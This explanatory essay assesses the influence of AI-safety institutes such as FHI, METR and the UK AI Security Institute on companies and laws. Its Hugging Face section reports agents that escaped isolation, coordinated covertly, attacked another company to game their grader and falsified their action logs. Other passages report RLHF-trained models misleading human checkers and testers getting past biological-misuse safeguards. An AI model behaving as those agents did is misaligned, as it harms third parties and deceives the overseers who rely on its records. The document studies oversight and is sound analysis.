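Nick Bostrom founded FHI with money from James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur who was making a very large donation to Oxford. The university set it up to run for three years. At first it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and its main subject was the ethics of enhancing human abilities, partly because a European grant paid for that work. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers. Sandberg concedes that some of this work may have served the grants more than the institute's purpose.

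AI became central to FHI's work by accident. In 2009 Bostrom started a book about existential risks in general, and its chapter on AI grew until it replaced the rest. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and circulated an early manuscript of the book there. It then hired Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on AI safety. The book, *Superintelligence*, appeared in 2014 and became a bestseller.

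One of the book's main ideas was the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal. MIRI's founders had made the mistake of assuming otherwise in 2000. Eric Drexler, who also worked at FHI, was a critic of the book's approach. He argued in 2019 that companies could get most of the benefits of very capable AI from many specialised services, without needing a single agent with its own goals.

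FHI was also among the first to survey AI researchers systematically about when they expected human-level AI. It ran a small survey in 2011, and Katja Grace led a much larger one in 2017. Other groups now run such surveys routinely, although respondents show little agreement.

By 2017 FHI's staff had concluded that a technical solution would not be enough if companies or governments failed to use it. Allan Dafoe joined that year to start a Governance of AI Program, which published a research agenda and grew into FHI's largest team. The program left Oxford in 2021 to escape the philosophy faculty's administrative rules and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

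FHI's funding grew after the book was published. Martin's school at Oxford had given it £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. Open Philanthropy granted £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the largest donation the philosophy faculty had ever received. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff. It left much of the second grant unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process new appointments and later stopped them.

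### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. It occasionally relaxed the hiring rule after negotiation, but senior researchers left and the institute could not replace them. By June 2022 FHI was back to its 2017 size. In late 2023 the faculty said it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Staff blamed the university's bureaucracy. They once counted 308 emails needed to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the donor and the university had approved it. Jan Kulveit, who ran a Covid-19 forecasting project at FHI, was offered money to extend it worldwide and warn of a second wave, but the university would have found it too hard to accept the grant, and the extension never happened.

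Ough found that the university also had complaints. FHI staff used the wrong email system and travelled without risk assessments. The faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, but FHI cared more about ideas that might improve the world. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who had put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. Both men wanted FHI to succeed, which makes their criticism more credible.

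A scandal then weakened FHI further. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Critics took the email and the apology as evidence that concern for the far future had roots in eugenics. The university suspended him, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. According to Bostrom, the university also told him that the email had nothing to do with FHI's closure, and that the university lacked the administrative capacity to manage FHI.

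Little is known about the faculty's side of the story, because its chair declined to be interviewed and the university answered Ough's questions with a statement it had already issued. The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied large questions about the future but published more conventional philosophy, worked under the same faculty and outlasted FHI. This is evidence against blaming the rules alone for FHI's closure.

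Sandberg admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how other departments would read its messages, and kept an informal structure that no longer suited its size. He thinks it succeeded by staying with neglected subjects before they were fashionable and by hiring across disciplines. He concludes from this that long-term money with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum. FHI's accounts support his conclusion, since its largest grant arrived shortly before it lost the ability to hire.

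FHI also offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30 per cent of them. Sandberg considers this a strength because it allowed the institute to take chances on unusual people. It probably also made jobs there insecure, and he does not say how many good researchers it put off.

### Did safety advocates speed up the race?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have connections to people around these two institutes. Some critics conclude that the early advocates of AI safety helped start the race they feared by introducing founders to investors, funding companies, or convincing ambitious people that AI would be immensely powerful.

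The best-known introduction is the one Yudkowsky made between DeepMind's founders and Peter Thiel, their first investor. FHI's link with DeepMind is weaker, because DeepMind already existed when Demis Hassabis, one of its founders, spoke at FHI's conference in January 2011.

OpenAI founders Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Altman called it the best thing he had seen on AI risk, and Musk praised it publicly and later gave money to FHI. In a May 2015 email to Musk, made public during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman wrote that people would almost certainly build advanced AI anyway and that somebody other than Google should do it first. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate the technology and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a good position to know, but he gave no details and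 was teasing a man who wanted to shut down his business.

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. One of them, Dario Amodei, had advised Open Philanthropy on its 2016 review of MIRI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an occasional visitor to FHI, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The round raised $124 million, and Moskovitz also invested.

| Company | Documented link | What nobody has shown |
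|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | An introduction to its first investor | That other investors would have taken much longer to appear |
| OpenAI | Founders who admired *Superintelligence*; Altman's later tribute to Yudkowsky | That Altman and Musk would not have started it, or would have started later |
| Anthropic | Early money from donors to AI safety | That its founders could not have raised the money elsewhere |

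People usually reply that these companies, or others like them, would have arisen anyway. Google had a deep-learning team by 2011 and Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013, and both could see the commercial value without warnings about extinction. Google researchers also invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Computing power was getting cheaper for everyone.

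That is a good answer to the claim that safety advocates caused the AI boom, but a weaker one to claims that they affected its timing or the number of companies now competing. Altman's 2015 email shows how fear of AI could add a competitor. People who believe the technology is coming and that the leader cannot be trusted may decide they should build it too. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, an extra team can increase the danger. A new team can also reduce the danger if it is more careful and its rivals copy its precautions.

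People in these circles very probably helped particular companies to start sooner or grow faster, but nobody has estimated how much sooner the most capable systems arrived as a result. Term sheets, rejected offers and letters from the founding years would help with that estimate, because they would show which other investors were interested. The founders' later recollections are less useful, since by then each had a reputation to protect.

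### How much earlier did AI risk become a research subject?

Supporters of the institutes claim a welcome effect of the same kind, that AI risk became a research subject years earlier because of them. To test this, an assessor needs a date for when it became one. A reasonable choice is 2015, when the Future of Life Institute's grants paid researchers outside the small founding group to work on AI safety. The first mention of the risk would be too early, because individual thinkers had worried about intelligent machines for decades before that.

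The institutes clearly contributed to that. Bostrom's book had come out the year before, FHI staff took part in the Puerto Rico conference that preceded the grants, and FHI researchers received $1.8 million of the money. Karnofsky's surprise at how well AI researchers received the book is further evidence.

It is harder to estimate when the same thing would have happened without MIRI or FHI. Deep learning was already succeeding by 2012, and engineers might soon have noticed their systems pursuing the wrong goals, which suggests a date as early as 2016. Or it might not have happened until 2023, after ChatGPT, when the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warned of extinction. But the institutes' earlier work may have contributed to those warnings, so even 2023 could be too early.

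Someone who considers 2016, 2018 and 2023 equally likely would estimate that the institutes brought the subject forward by four years, the average of one, three and eight. Someone else could use the same facts to defend an estimate of one year or eight.

Dividing the credit between the two institutes is harder still, because Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference, he and Bostrom wrote together, and either institute might have sustained work on the subject without the other. If removing both would have delayed that work by four years, but removing either one alone would have delayed it by six months, their separate counterfactual impacts add up to only one year. Sandberg himself says that FHI was not the only early actor on many of its topics, and that many of its associates did most of the work of building the fields.

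Research on fairness in machine learning is a partial comparison. It became a field in the same decade without either institute, largely because people could see real systems discriminating. AI risk had no such visible failures before 2015, which suggests that research on it depended more on people willing to argue from theory.

Someone could still get better evidence by asking the recipients of the 2015 grants when they first took the risk seriously and who or what persuaded them, then checking their answers against old emails and grant applications. If most had reached the idea through their own experiments, the institutes' head start would look short. Citations could provide a second check, though researchers often cite a famous book that had no effect on their work. Counting AI safety papers before and after 2014 would be less informative, because AI research as a whole was growing quickly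 and some of the increase may have been relabelled work.

A head start is also valuable only if people use the time well. MIRI says its own technical programmes produced little that would align a smarter system, so the benefit of the early years must lie mostly in the concepts and people that came out of them.

### Judging an institute by its ideas and alumni

FHI's former staff have had more visible influence than most of its papers. Jan Leike, for example, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Frontier developers use this method to make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but it also made language models far more pleasant to use, and so easier to sell. An assessor who credits FHI with the safety benefit should also count the capability spillover against it, and should give both less weight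 because Leike did this work after he left.

Owain Evans and colleagues at FHI produced TruthfulQA, which major developers still use. Because scores on it rise with general capability, its wide adoption is weak evidence that it made models safer.

An institute's distinguished alumni show that it attracted talented people, but they might have done equally well elsewhere. A fairer test would compare FHI's alumni with applicants it nearly hired. If those applicants had similar careers in AI safety, FHI mainly selected talent. FHI probably changed the careers of some people it hired if the applicants it turned down went into banking or conventional philosophy instead. Nobody has published such a comparison, but an institute that keeps its shortlists could make one with little effort.

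Ideas take a long time to show their value. When FHI's first three-year term ended in 2008, it had produced many papers on human enhancement, a subject it later largely dropped, but no book on AI. *Superintelligence* came out six years later. A short assessment would have missed most of what FHI became known for, but any unproductive institute could claim indefinitely that its ideas need more time. A funder can help test that claim by asking at each renewal whether people outside the institute's circle have begun to use its ideas, and for what.

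An institute's survival is a poor guide to whether it reduces risk. FHI closed, but GovAI continues the work of FHI's largest team. MIRI has more money than ever, though it has abandoned the research that donors once supported.

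## Influence on AI companies and governments

A decision by a company or government is easier to study than the gradual spread of an idea, because it has a date and often a written explanation. An assessor can compare the date and explanation with an institute's work and judge whether the work contributed to the decision. If it did, the institute achieved an outcome, though the decision may have done little to lower existential risk.

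### A test for influence

Historians and political scientists use process tracing to explain single events. They work out what evidence each possible explanation would have left behind, then look for it. John Mayne developed a related method, contribution analysis, around 2000 while working for Canada's national audit office. The analyst starts with a programme's theory of change, gathers evidence for each step, looks for rival explanations, and decides whether the programme probably contributed to the outcome, without having to show that it was the only cause.

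Together, the two methods suggest four questions about an institute's work:

1. Did the work come before the decision?
2. Did the decision-maker rely on it?
3. What else could explain the decision?
4. Would somebody else have supplied the same work?

A change in a company's practice after an institute publishes a report is weak evidence that the company relied on the report, because it might have made the change anyway. If an assessor starts with even odds of reliance, and the company was certain to make the change with reliance and 70 per cent likely to make it without, the probability of reliance rises only from 50 to 59 per cent. A company document that names the report and describes the resulting change is much stronger evidence. If such a document would exist 60 per cent of the time with reliance and 3 per cent of the time without it, the probability rises from 50 to 95 per cent. But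 companies like to appear careful, and may thank outside experts whose advice changed nothing. If such a document would exist 20 per cent of the time without reliance, it would raise the probability only to 75 per cent.

### METR and company safety policies

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer state in advance which dangerous abilities it could handle safely, how it would test for them, and when it would pause. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have to stop users from getting that help and thieves from copying the model. If it could not prevent theft, it would stop building models with such abilities until it could.

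Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's proposal appeared, so the published proposal cannot have caused it. But METR had already been consulting several parties about the idea. In the policy, Anthropic thanked METR's team for its help and said the team's framework had inspired the company's approach, which is good evidence that Anthropic relied on METR's work.

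Anthropic might have written a similar policy without METR. It had said in March 2023 that it planned to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. The people involved also knew one another well. METR thanked Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, for help with the proposal's wording. METR probably made Anthropic's policy more specific, especially about testing, and may have brought it forward by some months.

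METR's influence on other companies is harder to separate from government pressure. By February 2025, METR could list published policies from eight companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. But sixteen companies had promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would publish such policies. METR's idea may have reached those governments, since a British minister had discussed responsible scaling in a speech before METR published its proposal. The dates alone don't show how much of the Seoul promise came from METR.

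A company can also adopt a safety policy without changing much else. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows companies' safety commitments, called the policies "mostly toothless" when the Seoul deadline arrived. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

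METR foresaw this problem in its 2023 proposal, which allowed a developer to continue if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous, but only after it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would also have to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's change is therefore partly consistent with METR's idea, but it removes the part most likely to prevent a catastrophe. An assessor who credited METR with reducing risk when Anthropic adopted the pledge should now withdraw much of that credit.

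The policies still have some effect. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models, and METR reviews sections of them. Its most recent review, in November 2026, covered a section on automated research. Such reviews would be harder to arrange if companies had never agreed to put their commitments in writing.

### Seventeen recommendations to OpenAI

A clearer example of uptake is OpenAI's response to METR's advice on testing gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download and modify. Before the release, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible, to find out whether a malicious user could turn the model into a serious biological or cyber threat. METR (2025) reviewed the method, made 17 recommendations, and then checked what OpenAI had done about them.

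| Type of recommendation | Number made | Number carried out, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out dangerous abilities more fully | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Further information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |

METR counted eight recommendations as carried out, while OpenAI said it had adopted nine. The difference may come from a request for clear danger thresholds, which METR thought OpenAI had only partly addressed.

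One recommendation was to check ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten experts on the other three biology tests, so the assessment depended heavily on this one. An earlier version of the test had overestimated models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. It also retrained the copy on more relevant biology data, as METR had suggested.

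METR's recommendations came before the changes, and OpenAI explained which ones it adopted and why. Other outside reviewers also made recommendations, so METR may not deserve all the credit, but its review very likely improved the experiment.

It is much less clear that the review affected the decision to release the model. OpenAI set the scope of the review, excluding any suggestion that it could not carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether the release was wise. When METR asked again about the thresholds, OpenAI replied that it had set them before testing but did not disclose them. The company therefore relied on its own tests, which METR had improved, and on its own undisclosed standard, so outsiders could not check how it had used the results.

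METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison between the published research and an earlier draft. METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings from six days at OpenAI's offices.

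About 1,200 agents, meant to work separately, had discovered that they could exchange messages through a system for installing software. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to deceive the program that marked their answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Some also learned to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the records investigators examined contained small falsifications. This finding matters well beyond the incident because developers use such records to supervise their models.

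OpenAI has since strengthened its security. It isolates risky experiments more strictly and automatically monitors the written reasoning of its strongest models when they use tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must stop the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run.

OpenAI made many of these changes before the investigators published their report on 26 August. It restricted its models' use of tools immediately after the incident, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described several other changes on 18 August. Wijk and colleagues had given OpenAI two private reports by then, which may have influenced these decisions. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the new safeguards to the incident and to the abilities of Astra, a model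 OpenAI was about to release. It mentions the outside investigation only as a separate piece of work.

The investigators contributed to OpenAI's understanding of the incident, since they say OpenAI's technical report drew partly on their findings. There is little evidence that they caused the new safeguards. OpenAI had the same records, was already working with the security company CrowdStrike, and had an urgent reason to act after its agents broke into another company. Without METR and Redwood, OpenAI would probably have made most of the same changes, but the public would have had to rely on the company's own account of what its models had done.

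OpenAI limited even that independent account by choosing the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and excluding its own response and planned remedies. It has since admitted that an internal team saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May. OpenAI therefore did not ask the outside investigators to find out why this warning, six weeks before the attack, had failed to prevent it.

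OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version had over a hundred. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, complained that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for allowing an independent investigation.

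### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded the institute in November 2023 and can give it access to national security expertise that charities lack. The institute's most clearly documented effects are on safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the institute had been trying since May to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its rules, and retrained the systems that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic reported the same month that British and American government testers had found a way around its safeguards, and that it had redesigned the safeguards to address the underlying weakness.

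These cases provide good evidence on the first three questions. A company that closes a specific gap soon after an outsider reports it probably acted because of the report. The companies have a reason to publicise successful cooperation with governments, but they describe particular changes, which is more convincing than general thanks.

Somebody else might have found the same weaknesses, since AI companies employ people to attack their own safeguards and some pay outsiders who discover flaws. But OpenAI gave the institute unusual access to unreleased versions of the safeguards and to the reasoning of an internal monitoring model. A reasonable guess is that the institute found some flaws months earlier than other friendly testers would have. How much the earlier discovery helped depends on whether anyone would have used the flaws to cause a catastrophe, which nobody knows.

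The institute has had less visible influence on whether companies release a model at all. It and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024 and published their results about two weeks afterwards. They did not judge whether the model was safe enough, and had no power to stop the release. Companies also chose whether to give access to their models, and Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading companies had not given the institute the early access that the British government thought they had promised.

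The institute's effect on government policy is harder to trace. In July 2024 the new British government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The institute's briefings may have influenced ministers in private, but to establish this, an assessor would need documents in which officials cite a test result as the reason for a decision. Other governments created similar bodies, which shows that they liked the institute as a model, but doesn't show that its findings changed their policies.

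Other testers have adopted the institute's tools. METR, for example, replaced its own software for measuring AI agents with Inspect, a free testing platform the institute built. METR could have kept using its old software, though, so Inspect may have saved it time without changing what it could measure.

### Embedded evaluators

Outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Embedded evaluators work inside the company and can follow a model's development, read internal records and speak to staff. In January 2025, METR argued that models can be dangerous before release, and that testing them shortly before release is not enough. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let embedded evaluators into Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

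Institutes had therefore argued for similar measures well before the pledges, but these had other causes too. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Amodei called for slower development after researchers had left Anthropic and warned publicly about existential threats. The Hugging Face attack had also embarrassed OpenAI. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to use independent outside auditors or evaluators. Institutes probably influenced the form of the pledges more than the decision to make them.

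Anthropic has made the more substantial start. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

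OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four assessors. The two companies' arrangements differ a good deal:

| Assessor and company | Main subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic has no veto but may require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological risks in one company report | Narrow access; publication needs approval |
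| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | On site for six weeks; findings for OpenAI and the public |
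| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms on which their staff will work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. For example, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

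In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messaging system, and she thinks only two can really talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

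Other pressures may explain OpenAI's November announcement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* connects the assessments with the company's commitments at the White House. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the week of the announcement, citing the Hugging Face attack and about 80 other signs of lost control. The lawsuit probably didn't cause the agreements, because OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising contracts, and Transluce had announced its agreement on 13 November.

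The companies might also have met their pledges without the nonprofits, by hiring contractors as assessors. Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a large consulting company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). If contractors could have replaced the nonprofits, the nonprofits' counterfactual impact would come mainly from their expertise and the publication rights they negotiated.

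Some evidence suggests that negotiation made a difference. Reuters reported that both companies at first wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish. Anthropic became more open during the talks and accepted that METR could publicly dispute its redactions. METR had published its own list of conditions the day before, but the talks had clearly begun earlier.

So far, the pledges have produced access and promises of reports, which do not yet show a reduction in risk. The first useful evidence would be a company changing a training run, delaying a release or fixing a weakness because an embedded team found something the company's own staff had missed.

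### Laws that require audits

Illinois SB 315 requires outside audits by law, so companies can't withdraw from them as they could from a voluntary arrangement. To judge whether institutes influenced the bill, an assessor would compare its successive drafts with institutes' published proposals, check hearing records, and ask the drafters where the wording came from. Similar ideas alone would not prove influence, because legislators can copy a provision from another state without reading the research behind it.

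In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year. One institute's influence on the bill is easy to establish because the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, co-sponsored it. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had been interested in the subject for some time. METR's 2023 proposal, which named outside audits and state regulation as long-term aims, noted that a California senator had already discussed responsible scaling.

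Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of academics to advise him. Wiener used their report in writing SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. That law requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but not to undergo an outside audit.

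Of the two ideas, California adopted the one that companies had already practised. This fits METR's 2023 prediction that voluntary policies could provide experience for later regulation. The companies' experience may have made the requirement easier to accept, or lawmakers may have chosen the version that large companies opposed least. Both may be true, but if the second is, the law is less likely to change what companies do.

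Legislators would probably have thought of audits without institutes concerned with existential risk. Financial auditing is much older than AI, and in 2021 New York City passed a law that requires independent audits of hiring software for bias. That law also suggests that an audit requirement may not be enough on its own. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) found that only 18 of 391 employers had published an audit. Employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law applied to their software, so those that hadn't published one were not necessarily breaking it.

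An AI law could avoid this by naming the developers it covers and giving auditors access to specific records. Institutes with experience inside companies could help draft these provisions, because they know which records matter and how a company can make them hard to use. An assessor might find their contribution in a single clause about access, even if somebody else wrote the rest of the bill.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

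Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-documented example of technical safety research entering commercial products. It is also the standard example of capability spillover, because it made models easier to sell. Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues described an influential version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They worked mainly at OpenAI and DeepMind, so RLHF is better evidence for the influence of safety research in general than for that of independent institutes.

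People often find it easier to recognise good behaviour than to define it. In RLHF, a person compares two answers and chooses the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts these choices:

chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

The predicted chance is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and 88 per cent if A scores two points higher. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers with high scores. In the 2017 experiments, about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip that nobody knew how to specify in code.

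OpenAI later applied the method to language models. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used nearly the same method to train ChatGPT, which it launched in November 2022.

The research came first, and OpenAI described how it used the method. People disagree about how soon companies would have built similar products without the method, and about whether the benefit to safety justified any acceleration.

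Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He thought researchers needed to solve simple alignment problems before they could make progress on harder ones, such as supervising systems whose work people cannot check. He also thought RLHF had added little to companies' profits by then, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He argued that companies would have had more reason to invent the method themselves as it became more valuable, and that if safety researchers had held it back, people would have underestimated AI for longer. AI might then have advanced more suddenly when somebody discovered what the models could do.

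Critics such as Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano published his defence, replied that this greatly underestimates the effect of ChatGPT. Its success brought enormous investment into AI and pushed competitors to move faster. If RLHF made a popular chatbot possible even a year earlier, its indirect effect on the race between companies could have been much larger than the technical improvement. They also doubt that RLHF helps with the most dangerous systems, because a system that can predict how people will judge it may learn to get their approval without doing what they want.

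Later experiments support part of each argument. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues at Meta trained a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without RLHF. People judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases. Imitation could produce a useful chatbot, as Christiano had said. However, Meta started from a stronger model than companies had in 2020 and had already seen ChatGPT succeed.

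Evidence also supports the critics' worry about pleasing the judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check a model's answers in a short time. People were more likely to accept wrong answers as correct after the model had been trained with RLHF, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. The model had become more persuasive but no better at the tasks. This shows that RLHF can weaken the human supervision it depends on, though not that it makes a catastrophe more likely.

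The disagreement is about whether RLHF removed more risk than it added by bringing advanced AI forward. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and each additional year of preparation would reduce it by half a percentage point. If RLHF brought advanced AI forward by six months, the lost preparation would add a quarter of a percentage point, and the method would have to remove more than that to do more good than harm. If it brought AI forward by only one month, it would need to remove a sixth as much. Christiano's defence therefore depends heavily on the acceleration having been short.

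RLHF probably brought useful chatbots forward by some months and made the first popular ones safer and easier to use. Its effect on existential risk could be positive or negative. Before publishing a similar technique, an institute could ask whether companies would want it even if they did not care about safety. If they would, the technique will spread easily, but the institute should expect more capability spillover and less counterfactual impact.

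### Independence and false assurance

Outside testers depend on companies for access. Wijk and colleagues stand by the conclusions of their Hugging Face report, but they admit that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected their judgement when they drafted and edited it. This admission makes the report more credible, but it also shows how a company can influence assessors without threatening or paying them.

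METR does not take payment from companies for such assessments, though it accepted about $400,000 of free computing for this one. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could easily survive without any company's money. But it still depends on companies for access. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's research on sabotage by AI models, METR relied partly on internal documents and staff interviews that Anthropic supplied.

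Assessors who earn money from the companies have a more familiar conflict of interest. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not do other significant business with the company they examine. Companies can also choose among assessors, so those who want the next contract may hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding.

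Employees may be cautious too. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk. If he is right, embedded evaluators will learn less, even when their contracts promise interviews.

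The more serious danger is that people relax after a favourable outside test. Suppose ten models in a hundred are dangerous, and the company has a safeguard that stops half of them from doing harm, so five cause harm. If an outside test detects half of the dangerous models, and the company abandons its safeguard because it trusts the test, five would still cause harm, but people would believe that the situation had improved. If the company kept the safeguard, and the test and safeguard failed independently, the number would fall to 2.5.

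The Hugging Face attack shows that a test can completely miss a danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no examination of the finished model could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. The argument favors a service Apollo wants to provide, but OpenAI's own account confirms that the agents had misbehaved during training. A public report that the finished model had passed its tests would have been accurate but would not have revealed that misbehavior.

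Embedded teams can see more, but still only part of a large company's work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will have to leave much of what they receive unread. METR has promised to describe the limits of its access, which should help careful readers, but politicians and customers may notice only that independent researchers were involved.

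Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. An assessor could check for this influence by asking each company to list the adverse findings, what it did about each one and how long it took. A finding that delayed a profitable release would be better evidence of influence than any number of access agreements.

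## Cost-effectiveness estimates and forecasts for donors

Donors have to choose between institutes that produce very different things, such as a testing method, a draft law or a fellowship. A cost-effectiveness estimate is meant to compare them on one scale, ideally the reduction in existential risk per dollar. The arithmetic is easy, but most of the inputs are guesses, and reasonable guesses can lead to estimates that differ by a factor of thousands.

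### Multiplying the steps

The simplest estimate has four parts:

reduction in risk = risk without the institute × chance that this kind of research matters × chance of uptake × the institute's counterfactual share

The second part is the chance that the research would prevent a catastrophe if developers or governments used it. The third is the chance that they use it. The last is the fraction of the benefit that nobody else would have supplied.

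Here are two illustrative sets of guesses:

| | Optimist | Sceptic | Optimist's figure ÷ sceptic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without the institute | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Chance that this kind of research matters | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 |
| Chance of uptake | 0.2 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Counterfactual share | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5 |
| Reduction in risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 million | 2,000 |

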